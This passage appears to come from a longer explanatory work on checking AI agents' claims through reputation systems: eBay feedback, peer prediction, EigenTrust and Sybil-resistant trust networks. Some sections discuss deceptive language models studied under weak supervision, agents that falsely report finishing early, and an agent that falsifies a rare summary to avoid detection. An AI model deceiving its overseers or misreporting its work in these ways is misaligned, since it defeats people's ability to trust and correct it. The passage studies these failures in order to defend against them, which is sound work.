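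Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Three agents from three companies may all run on the same language model, which makes them more like copies of one program than independent agents. Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

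For a quorum of two, this means that if both models fail the same 100 questions on Helm, comparing their answers would expose about 40 of those failures, instead of the 67 expected if errors were random. For two closely related Llama models, which agreed on 97% of their shared failures, comparison would expose only 3 of every 100. Kim and colleagues also found agreement above 99% between a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, though the two have no publicly stated connection. Buyers who choose agents from different companies may therefore get less independence than they expect.

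Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are tempting, and random choice is an easy baseline to exceed. But comparing results fails whenever models give the same wrong answer, whatever the cause. Better models do not solve this problem. They make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after allowing for shared companies and designs.

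*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) adds more recent evidence for this. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that accepts the majority and discards the rest, as BOINC's does, would often have thrown away the correct answer. When agents disagree, having a person read the contract may be more useful than accepting the majority's answer.

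Using one model to check another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts any mistake it would have made itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take answers from an outside source. Among sources with equal error rates, the most harmful is the one whose mistakes match the wrong answers the model already favours.

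Comparing reports of finished work is no safer. If three agents on the same model all tend to stop early and say they are done, their reports will match. Ringers would help more, because they can work even when agents make the same errors. The manufacturer could add an invented contract with an odd termination clause to the forty real ones and check whether the summary mentions the clause. If it doesn't, the agent either skipped that file or missed the clause, and the manufacturer has reason to check the rest.

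## eBay feedback and the problem of paying for honest ratings

BOINC's server could check a volunteer's result by having another machine repeat the job, but the auction site eBay could not repeat a sale and never saw the goods. Buyers normally paid a stranger first and then waited for the parcel. The seller's description was a self-reported claim that nobody could check until the buyer opened the parcel. eBay therefore collected buyers' opinions and showed them to future buyers.

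After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add one line of text. A seller's score was the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively, and eBay displayed it on the page of every item the seller listed. Each user counted only once, so a friend could not raise the score by buying repeatedly. A bidder could click on the score to read the comments, but could not search for the negative ones. New users started at zero and had a sunglasses icon beside their names for the first 30 days.

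In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) studied eBay's records from 1999. Across 1,000 sellers, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months. A cheated buyer could therefore do the seller little harm by not returning, and could punish the seller only through a public record.

The record did help to predict trouble. From 36,233 sales, Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated the chance *p* that a sale would end in a neutral or negative rating for the seller:

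```
ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.94 + 0.77 × ln(problems + 1) − 0.51 × ln(positives + 1)
```

Here "problems" means the seller's earlier neutral and negative ratings. The formula gives a risk of 1.91% for a newcomer, 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no problems, and 0.53% for a seller with 100 positives and three negatives. eBay's net score would show the last two sellers as 100 and 97, although the seller with 97 is about three times as risky.

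### What a good name was worth

Sellers with high scores may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and sell better goods, so comparing their prices with other sellers' does not isolate the value of the score. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one man sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of matching lots, such as two batches of Valentine cards. A random device decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his established name and which under a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and the same kind of description. The experiment ran for twelve weeks.

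Two pairs had mismatched starting prices, which left 198. The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Allowing for the unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

That figure is uncertain, despite the experiment's good design. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, and some of the difference may come from past customers who remembered Swanson and did not need his score. Counting bidders separately for each lot, 24% of those on the established account's lots had already left him feedback, compared with 11% on the new accounts' lots.

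*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports a larger gap. Sellers with 10,000 reviews charged 35% more on average than sellers with one review. But badly rated sellers in that market tended to leave, so those who stayed may have been better from the start.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought postcards from three of Swanson's new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each. They then listed 35 more pairs of lots, and the accounts with negative comments sold 14 while the clean ones sold 16. That difference is too small to mean anything, and prices showed no penalty either. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders looked at the net score and never clicked through to the comments. They cite another study that found the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

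If they are right, people act on the mark beside the claim and rarely open the evidence behind it. This weakness may matter less when the buyer is software, which could read every comment in seconds. It would still matter whenever a person glances at an Agent Card and sees the word "attested".

### Why almost every rating was positive

Buyers rated the seller in about 52% of the sales that Resnick and Zeckhauser examined, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive. Most of the sales probably did go well, but dissatisfied buyers also had a reason to keep quiet, because the seller could give them a negative rating in return. Sellers gave buyers a negative rating 19.4% of the time after a complaint, compared with 1.2% overall. Not all of this was retaliation, because sometimes both sides had a genuine grievance, as when the post lost a parcel.

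Buyers' ratings also varied with who rated first. When a satisfied seller rated the buyer first, only 8 of the roughly 5,100 ratings that buyers gave in return (about 0.16%) were neutral or negative. When a satisfied seller waited for the buyer to rate first, the figure was 0.81%. Sellers who rated early may have been better at their job, but an early compliment may also have made it awkward to complain.

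eBay changed its rules twice in response. *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, a 2018 study of an online labour market, recounts that in 2007 eBay introduced anonymous ratings of sellers and showed them only in aggregate. In January 2008 it went further and allowed sellers to leave only positive feedback for buyers, according to *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011). Sellers could no longer retaliate, but ratings of buyers became worthless. Buyers could also still threaten a seller with a bad rating to get what they wanted.

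Ratings stayed high anyway. *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021) gives the median eBay seller's score as 100% positive and the tenth percentile as 98.21%, so a seller with 98% positive ratings scores lower than about nine in ten sellers. The same paper reports that passengers gave five stars to nearly 90% of Uber trips in Chicago in early 2017. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) reports that almost 95% of Airbnb hosts average at least 4.5 stars out of 5, and that Uber and Lyft drivers risk losing their accounts if they fall below five stars. A passenger who knows about that risk may give five stars to an ordinary ride out of kindness.

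Fear of retaliation can't explain all of this. On one labour platform, the average rating rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years, and *Designing Informative Rating Systems* suggests that norms had shifted until raters gave even an average experience the top mark. Private feedback, which the rated worker never sees, predicted later ratings better than public feedback did. In a randomised trial, replacing numbers with phrases such as "the best I have ever hired" reduced rating inflation. According to the same study, the gains from either remedy may fade as users adapt.

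### Why newcomers have to pay dues

A seller with a bad record could also open another eBay account with a new email address. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how this harms everyone else.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the past actions recorded under a name, but not who is using it.

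If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now, by earning 2 instead of 1, but loses 2 in the next round, when the partner cheats in return, so cheating is a net loss.

If players can change names for free, a player can cheat, drop the name and come back as a newcomer. If veterans treat newcomers as well as they treat each other, the cheater escapes punishment and can earn 2 in every round. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any act of cheating, but in a large group somebody will cheat by mistake in almost every round, and a single malicious player could end all cooperation for fun.

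So a player who starts again has to lose at least the 1 that cheating gains. Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, and the rules don't count this against the veterans. A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. When newcomers are rare, veterans need to cheat them about half the time, which makes the average loss 1 and cancels the gain from cheating and starting again.

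Honest newcomers lose out too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Distrusting newcomers also lowers total earnings, since a veteran and a newcomer who could have earned 2 between them earn only 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the group loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A better formula for combining ratings therefore can't remove the distrust of newcomers as long as new names are free.

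On eBay, new sellers paid their dues through lower prices and slower sales. Swanson seems to have paid them on his new accounts, although he was as reliable as ever. A contract agent with a new key should likewise expect small jobs or low fees at first. Dues deter cheating only when the cheater would gain less than the dues cost, so they may not protect a manufacturer that gives an agent an unusually valuable job.

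An entry fee would also deter cheating, without the mistreatment. But players differ in wealth, so a fee large enough to stop a rich player from cheating and paying again may keep poor players out.

Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one such name for each setting, for example a group of related support forums, and never a second. To keep the name secret even from the intermediary, they use a technique called a blind signature, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. Ann writes her new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she has not had a name before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies that signature onto the sheet. Ann takes out the sheet and now has a certified name that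 the intermediary has never seen. (She should wait a while before using it, or the intermediary could guess from the timing.)

Everyone then cooperates with certified newcomers and distrusts anyone without a certificate. The certificate attests only that its holder has no other certified name in that setting. This stops people from escaping a bad record by taking a new name, so the reputation system no longer has to punish every newcomer.

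The scheme assumes that everyone starts with a key tied to their true identity. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the person or company operating the agent, since copying an agent is about as easy as making a new key. Operators could still set up new companies, though that takes more effort than generating a key.

### Paying raters to be honest

Permanent names would not make buyers rate sellers, or rate them honestly. A site could pay for each rating, but a careless rating would earn as much as a careful one. It could pay raters who agree with one another, but that discourages complaints, because a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, and so will report "good" to match.

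*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; final version 2005) proposed a method called peer prediction. Each rater sends a report to a centre, which uses it to forecast what another rater will say. The centre then pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast was.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience with probability 0.85, and a low-quality one with probability 0.45. Overall, then, 65% of experiences are good. After one good experience, the chance that the product is of high quality rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.85 / 0.65, or about 0.654. The chance that another rater will have a good experience is therefore

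```
0.654 × 0.85 + 0.346 × 0.45 = 0.712
```

After a bad experience, the same calculation gives 0.536. The centre makes these forecasts itself, so the rater only has to report "good" or "bad".

One way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. These scores are always negative, and those closer to zero are better. (The centre can add a fixed sum so that raters don't end up owing money.) That gives four possible scores:

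| First rater reports | Other rater reports "good" | Other rater reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | −0.340 | −1.243 |
| "bad" | −0.624 | −0.767 |

Suppose the rater believes the other rater will be honest. After a good experience, reporting "good" has an expected score of 0.712 × (−0.340) + 0.288 × (−1.243), or about −0.60, while reporting "bad" has an expected score of about −0.67. After a bad experience, the expected scores are about −0.69 for reporting "bad" and −0.76 for reporting "good". (Miller and colleagues give −0.75 for the last figure because they rounded the probabilities first.) The honest report has the higher expected score in both cases, even though a rater who had a bad experience still thinks it more likely than not that the other will report "good".

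However, the reward for honest effort is small. A rater who reports "good" without trying the product earns about −0.656 on average, while one who tries it and reports honestly earns about −0.632. If trying it takes a dollar's worth of effort, the centre has to pay more than $41 per point to make the effort worthwhile. One rater's payment could then vary by about $37 depending on what one other rater reported. Miller and colleagues suggest reducing this variation by averaging the scores over several other raters.

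Sellers are harder to rate than products because a seller can change between one buyer and the next. The method depends on a link between raters' experiences, and Miller and colleagues warn that such changes could break it. An agent whose operator quietly replaces its model poses the same problem.

### When everyone says "good"

A rater does best by reporting honestly if the other rater is honest. But if the other rater always reports "good", reporting "good" earns −0.34 and reporting "bad" earns −0.62, whatever the product was like. Everyone reporting "good" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it earns raters more than honesty, which averages −0.63. This is a serious objection to paying raters this way on a site like eBay, where 99.1% of buyers' ratings were already positive.

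Miller and colleagues propose making each rater fund another rater's payment, so that the group as a whole can't profit by colluding. But a rater can't affect the amount she pays out, so her best report doesn't change, and universal praise remains an equilibrium. The researchers also suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in. When the pattern of reports looks suspicious, they would call in an outside expert, an attester of the kind the ratings were meant to make unnecessary.

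Other methods reward information instead of predictable answers. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. If everyone says "good" and everyone expects that, the answer is no more common than predicted, so it doesn't score highly.

A mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu published in 2023 rewards a report for how much it improves the forecast. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gives to the other rater's answer after seeing the first report, minus the logarithm of the probability given before. In the product example, if the raters are honest, the report earns about 0.015 points on average. If everyone always says "good" and the forecaster knows it, the report doesn't improve the forecast and earns zero.

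The forecaster does have to know about the collusion. If it still expected honest raters, it would raise its forecast from 0.65 to 0.712 after each "good", and the colluding raters would earn about 0.09 points, six times the reward for honesty. The mechanism therefore pays forecasters for accuracy too, which gives them a reason to notice collusion. In equilibrium, no other arrangement then pays raters more than honesty, although some may pay as much. For instance, raters who all swapped the words "good" and "bad" would earn the same as honest ones, because their reports would be just as informative.

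### Peer prediction on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted this mechanism to evaluate and train language models without anyone having to supply the correct answers. One model's answer serves as the report, a second model's answer is the one to be predicted, and a third model, which can be much weaker than the other two, acts as the forecaster.

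For the training experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To try to undo the damage, they had four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them told to deceive, answer questions from a set of about 37,000 in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. A forecaster with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

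In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues instructed copies of one model to be either honest or deceptive, then checked whether they could tell the copies apart by their scores. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the forecaster. A likely reason is that the forecaster doesn't have to judge whether an answer is true, so a persuasive lie has less effect on the score.

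These results are strong for such a small forecaster, but the conditions were favourable. Only one of the four copies in the training experiment was deceptive, and the main theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not several that collude. The models also date from 2024 and answered exam questions, whereas an agent's closing message describes its own work.

Shared errors may be a greater obstacle than deliberate collusion. The original method assumes that raters make independent mistakes about a product of a given quality, but Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer. If two contract agents misread a notice period in the same way, each one's answer helps predict the other's, and both can score well.

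Payment also cannot elicit information that the rater does not have. A manufacturer that never discovers the nine unread contracts will honestly rate the agent "good," and the agent's next client may do the same.

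## EigenTrust and the limits set by fake identities

eBay kept every rating on its own servers, but file-sharing networks such as Gnutella had no company in the middle. In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers (the peers) send files directly to one another. A peer that wants a song broadcasts a query, other peers reply that they have it, and the first peer downloads it from one of them. Each reply is a self-reported claim. Malicious peers answered almost any query with decoys, files that had the right name but were broken or contained something else. A few files carried viruses, such as a worm that copied itself into a peer's Gnutella folder and changed the settings so that the peer would share it.

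Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, sought to identify bad peers instead of bad files, because a malicious peer can produce unlimited decoys. Their algorithm, EigenTrust, gives each peer one score based on the whole network's experience with it, and the peers calculate these scores jointly.

### Trust weighted by trust

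After each download, a peer rates the source +1 if the file was good and −1 if it was fake or the download broke off. Suppose peer 2 has downloaded nine good files and one bad one from peer 1, and two good files from peer 3. Its ratings of peer 1 add up to 8, and its ratings of peer 3 add up to 2.

Raw totals would be easy to abuse, because a malicious peer could report a million good downloads from a friend. EigenTrust therefore converts them into shares. If *s_ij* is peer *i*'s total for peer *j*, the share is

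```
c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / (sum of max(s_ik, 0) over all peers k)
```

Peer 2 gives 0.8 of its trust to peer 1 and 0.2 to peer 3. A peer's shares always add up to 1, however much it exaggerates.

This step loses some information. Negative totals count as zero, so a peer that has sent twenty fakes gets the same share as one that peer 2 has never met. Equal shares also don't show whether two sources are both excellent or both mediocre. But treating strangers like known cheats deters whitewashing, though it also disadvantages honest newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

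To look beyond its own experience, a peer can ask the peers it trusts whom they trust, and give each answer a weight equal to its trust in the peer that gave it. It can then ask their friends, and so on. Let *C* be the table of all shares and *t* the list of scores. Each round replaces *t* with *Cᵀt*, which means that a peer's new score is the sum of the shares others give it, each multiplied by the giver's own score. Under mild conditions, the scores settle at the same values whichever peer starts the process. (Mathematicians call the result an eigenvector, hence the name.)

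EigenTrust assumes that peers that supply authentic files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues thought this was likely, but one of the attacks they tested exploits this assumption.

A group of malicious peers can also give all their trust to one another, so that trust flows into the group and never leaves. The full rule deals with this by returning part of the trust to pre-trusted peers in every round:

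```
t(next) = (1 − a) × Cᵀ t + a × p
```

Here *p* divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. We can picture the rule as a visitor moving from peer to peer. At each step, the visitor jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability *a*, and otherwise chooses the next peer according to the current peer's shares. A peer's score is the fraction of time the visitor spends at that peer.

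### A network of four peers

Let peer 1 be the only pre-trusted peer, and let it trust only peer 2. Peer 2 gives 0.8 to peer 1 and 0.2 to peer 3, as before. Peers 3 and 4 are colluding and trust only each other. With *a* = 0.2, the scores must satisfy

```
t1 = 0.64 × t2 + 0.2
t2 = 0.8 × t1
t3 = 0.16 × t2 + 0.8 × t4
t4 = 0.8 × t3
```

The algorithm starts with all the trust at peer 1. After one round the scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, and after two they are 0.712, 0.16, 0.128 and 0. They converge to the values in the second row of this table, which also shows the scores for other choices of *a*.

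| *a* | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 | Peers 3 and 4 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never settles | never settles | 1 |

With *a* = 0, peers 1 and 2 lose a fifth of their remaining trust every two rounds, until peers 3 and 4 hold all of it and pass it back and forth. A larger *a* protects the network better but makes the scores depend more on the opinions of a few pre-trusted peers.

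Extra identities don't increase the colluders' total trust. With *a* = 0.2, peer 2 passes about 0.066 to peer 3 in each round, and the group keeps 80% of what it holds or receives, so its total settles at four times the inflow, or 0.26. If peer 3 created a thousand more fake peers, the whole group would still share 0.26.

The pre-trusted peers limit the gains from collusion but don't remove them, so a single accomplice still helps. Peer 3 scores 0.15 with peer 4 sending trust back, but it would score about 0.07 if it had no partner and gave its trust to peer 1.

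Kamvar and colleagues wanted the network to regulate itself without a central authority, but somebody still has to choose the pre-trusted peers. They suggested a very small number, such as the network's designers, who have little reason to harm it. If one of these peers joined the colluders, the group would receive a steady supply of trust directly from the system. The paper leaves open how best to choose the pre-trusted peers.

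### Score managers

A peer that calculated its own score could simply report a high one. EigenTrust gives the job to several other peers, called score managers.

The network picks each peer's score managers with hash functions, which turn any input into a number that looks random. Every peer is responsible for one region of a shared map. The network applies several hash functions to a peer's identifier, such as its internet address, and each result is a point on the map. The peer whose region contains that point becomes one of the score managers. Anyone who knows the identifier can repeat the calculation, find the managers, ask them all for the score, and take the majority answer if they disagree.

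A peer cannot choose its region, so it can't appoint itself or a friend to manage its score. Managers also don't know whose score they are calculating, which makes it harder for them to favour particular peers.

Colluders can still end up as a majority of the managers by chance. If three managers are picked at random from a network in which 10% of peers collude, colluders control the vote about 3% of the time. If 40% collude, they control it about 35% of the time. Kamvar and colleagues warned that a single group with more than 40% of the network could influence the scores.

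### Which attacks still worked

The EigenTrust paper tested the algorithm in simulations of a small network, usually with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. The conditions favoured the attackers, who linked to the ten peers with the most connections and so received many queries. The simulations also had good peers send a bad file 5% of the time, to allow for honest mistakes.

Peers chose among the available sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores. Always choosing the highest score would have sent nearly all requests to one popular peer. Peers also had a 10% chance of choosing a source with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a record.

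| Attack | What the malicious peers did | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | sent only fakes and praised any peer that sent them fakes | about 10% of downloads were fake |
| Collective | sent only fakes and passed all their trust around a ring | about 10% were fake |
| Camouflage | formed a ring but sent some genuine files | up to 28% were fake |
| Spies | some sent only genuine files and gave all their trust to others that sent only fakes | about 5,000 fake downloads for every 500 genuine uploads |

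EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads from the ring of malicious peers. Without it, about 87% of downloads were fake when 40% of peers were malicious. The scheme kept working even when the ring grew to 70% of the network, which is the paper's headline result. But those runs assumed that the score managers calculated every score correctly, and a ring of that size would win most of their votes. The 70% figure therefore applies to the formula, not to the whole system.

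The malicious peers, 20 out of 73, did the most damage with camouflage when they sent genuine files half the time. But this meant they had to distribute many of the genuine files they were trying to keep off the network.

Spies were more efficient than camouflage, which produced only about 2,500 fake downloads for the same 500 genuine uploads. A spy never sends a fake, so its good score is accurate for its files. Its ratings are dishonest, however, and EigenTrust has no separate score for ratings. Kamvar and colleagues expected attackers to prefer using spies.

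"The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" also describes two attacks without simulating them. In one, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and good files the rest of the time. This hardly affects its score, and EigenTrust has no defence against it. An agent that summarises 99 routine contracts properly and falsifies its summary of the hundredth would be just as hard to catch, even if the hundredth contract mattered far more than the others.

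A Sybil attack can exploit the 10% chance that EigenTrust reserves for newcomers. An attacker creates thousands of identities, sends one fake file from each and then discards it. The attacker could capture most of that 10% of traffic, and honest newcomers would almost never be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each new peer solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading distorted text in an image. A test that keeps out software would also keep out honest AI agents.

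### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

Douceur had already examined whether tests of this kind could work. Without an authority to vouch for them, two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. He considered requiring each identity to reply within a short time, to store a large amount of unique data, or to solve a computing puzzle before a deadline.

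Unequal resources undermine all three tests. To admit a cheap laptop, a network must set a test that the laptop can pass. An attacker with fifty times the laptop's resources can then pass as fifty participants.

Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use the same machine to pass it under any number of identities, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts from the stored data. But these tests take up most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

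Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, ten colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they want. Even one attacker with an ordinary machine can gain extra identities if the honest members don't coordinate their tests. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can take the test under a different name with each group of ten and end up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members.

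The unrealistic assumptions in Douceur's proof are that all participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and that the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad members.

The alternative is an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this, and that in practice it takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and costly. Some systems depend on an authority implicitly. A network that identifies peers by their internet addresses, for example, relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a change in their rules can weaken the network's defences.

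### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can make fake identities useless when participants can freely create them. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and ignores who the participants are, so swapping two participants' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else.

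The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose Ann has a higher score than Max. Max creates a fake duplicate of every participant, including Ann and himself, and makes the duplicates rate one another exactly as the originals do. A symmetric formula gives the two identical networks the same scores, so the fake Ann scores as high as the real one. Max now controls an identity with Ann's score, without having done anything useful or received a rating from an honest participant. The only symmetric formula that prevents this is one that gives everybody the same score.

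EigenTrust would have this weakness if *p* divided the trust equally among all peers. When only peer 1 is pre-trusted, copying the four-peer network achieves nothing, because no trust reaches the copies and they all score zero. The formula is then no longer symmetric, since it treats peer 1 differently from a duplicate with identical ratings. It still isn't fully Sybilproof, because peer 3 was able to double its score with one accomplice.

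Cheng and Friedman also described asymmetric functions, based on paths and flows, that do meet their conditions. One of these is maximum flow, which treats each link of trust as a pipe with a limited capacity. Ann's score for Max is the most that could flow through the network from her to him. If every route from Ann to Max and his fake identities goes through one pipe of capacity 10, none of them can score above 10, however many pipes he adds behind it.

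The drawback is that there is no longer one public score that everyone can look up. Each participant sees different scores, and a newcomer who does not yet trust anyone sees only zeros.

The protection also applies to each identity separately, not to their total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that Max can attach 1,000 fake identities directly to his own, each with a score of 10. This doesn't help him look more impressive, but if each score of 10 entitles its holder to a favour, he can collect 1,000 favours.

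### When reputation can be spent

In some systems, participants work for one another, for instance by uploading files or passing on each other's data. An accounting mechanism scores participants by tallying how much work each has done and received, and those who have contributed more get served first. A report that Ben worked for Ann therefore counts in Ben's favour and against Ann.

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, proved that such mechanisms are open to Sybil attacks if they meet four reasonable-sounding conditions:

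- Participants who have neither given nor received work don't affect anyone else's score.
- Names don't matter from any one participant's point of view. (This is weaker than Cheng and Friedman's symmetry, because different participants may still see different scores.)
- One good report from a known participant can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by making a false report about work.

In the proof, a stranger named Carla works for Max. Max truthfully reports this to Ann, and Carla's score rises enough for Ann to work for her. Now Max creates a fake identity. Before any reports, Ann has no more information about Carla than about the fake, so the same report from Max must raise the fake's score by the same amount. Ann then works for the fake, which has done nothing. The ban on profitable lying doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only false reports that benefit Max himself, and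 here the benefit goes to the fake.

Seuken and Parkes assumed that this attack required no work. Stannat and colleagues objected that Max must first have done some real work for Ann, or his reports would carry no weight. If one fake identity obtains one favour in return for that work, his gain is limited. Seuken and Parkes agreed. The theorem holds again if adding another fake identity doesn't lower the scores of the existing ones. Under that condition, Max can work for Ann once and then create as many fake identities as he likes, each of which obtains a favour.

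In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), Seuken and Parkes had already produced a version that counts the earlier work. They asked how far a recommendation should reach. Under strong transitive trust, Max can earn Ann's trust and then pass it to any number of strangers. If he does 10 hours of work for her and vouches for 100 fake identities that each receive one hour, he gets 100 hours for 10, and he can always add more identities. They proved that every mechanism with this property allows unlimited gains from fake identities, provided it also ignores names and unconnected participants and doesn't reward false reports.

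Weak transitive trust guarantees only that Max can pass his trust to one other participant. Seuken and Parkes built a mechanism of this kind in which Ann keeps a running balance for Max. The balance falls whenever she works for somebody on his recommendation, and once it runs out she stops acting on his recommendations. This limits his gains, though he can still get some work through a fake identity without lowering his own score.

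They could prevent even that by deducting the work from Max's own score. But an honest Max would then lose standing whenever someone he recommended received work, so he would have a reason to keep quiet about who had helped him. A mechanism that treats strangers alike can achieve any two of three aims, but not all three: useful recommendations, no reward for misreporting, and no profit from fake identities.

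In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) take a similar position for blockchain communities. They conjecture that no reputation system can simultaneously resist Sybil attacks, do without trusted parties and cover every kind of contribution. Their design tolerates fake identities but limits what an attacker can gain from them.

### AgentValve, a spending limit for agents

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the same idea to payments between AI agents. It responds to the ERC-8004 registries, where an earlier study had flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as possible members of coordinated campaigns. If agents use a public score to decide how much to pay a stranger, anyone who can fake the score can raise the payment. AgentValve replaces the score with a limit on how much money honest agents can have at risk.

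Each link in its network is an amount of money that one agent is prepared to risk on another. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent has a link worth $100 to a translation agent it has used before, and the translation agent has a link worth $60 to the contract agent. The purchasing agent wants to pay the contract agent $40. A program on the blockchain checks that both links have enough room, transfers the money and reserves $40 on each link. Until the purchasing agent gives its verdict on the work, only $20 remains available on the second link, so the program would refuse another $30 payment along that route. (A payment can also be split across several routes.)

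The verdict then changes the network:

| Purchasing agent's verdict | Effect on the two links | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| positive | the reserved $40 becomes available again | a direct $40 link to the contract agent |
| neutral, or no verdict before the deadline | the reserved $40 becomes available again | none |
| negative | both links permanently lose $40 | none |

Every payment from an honest agent to a fraudulent one must cross a link that some honest agent has extended to the fraudulent group. The combined capacity of those links is therefore the most that honest agents can have at risk at any one time. Fake identities cannot change that total by praising or paying each other.

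Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding up to 10,000 fake identities to networks with a fixed limit. Two simple policies based on public scores, one counting good reviews and the other adding up the value of well-reviewed sales, allowed 10,000 times the original amount, while AgentValve stayed at the limit. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence than this comparison, because the two simple policies had no defence against Sybil attacks and a better rival might come much closer to AgentValve.

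Like EigenTrust, the system needs a starting point. Its "TrustRoots" are agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and they extend the first links. A new provider can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a thousand fake providers would have to pay a thousand fees. This resembles the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered, and it has the same drawback for honest newcomers with little money.

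A malicious buyer could also exploit negative verdicts by paying for good work and then falsely complaining about it, which would destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in a route. If routes can have at most 16 links, a buyer can destroy at most $15 of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid to honest agents. An artificial network built as a worst case reached that limit, while in a network based on real Ethereum payments, the average never exceeded $3.60. But the buyer also receives services for its money, and perhaps refunds, so the attack may cost it much less than it paid.

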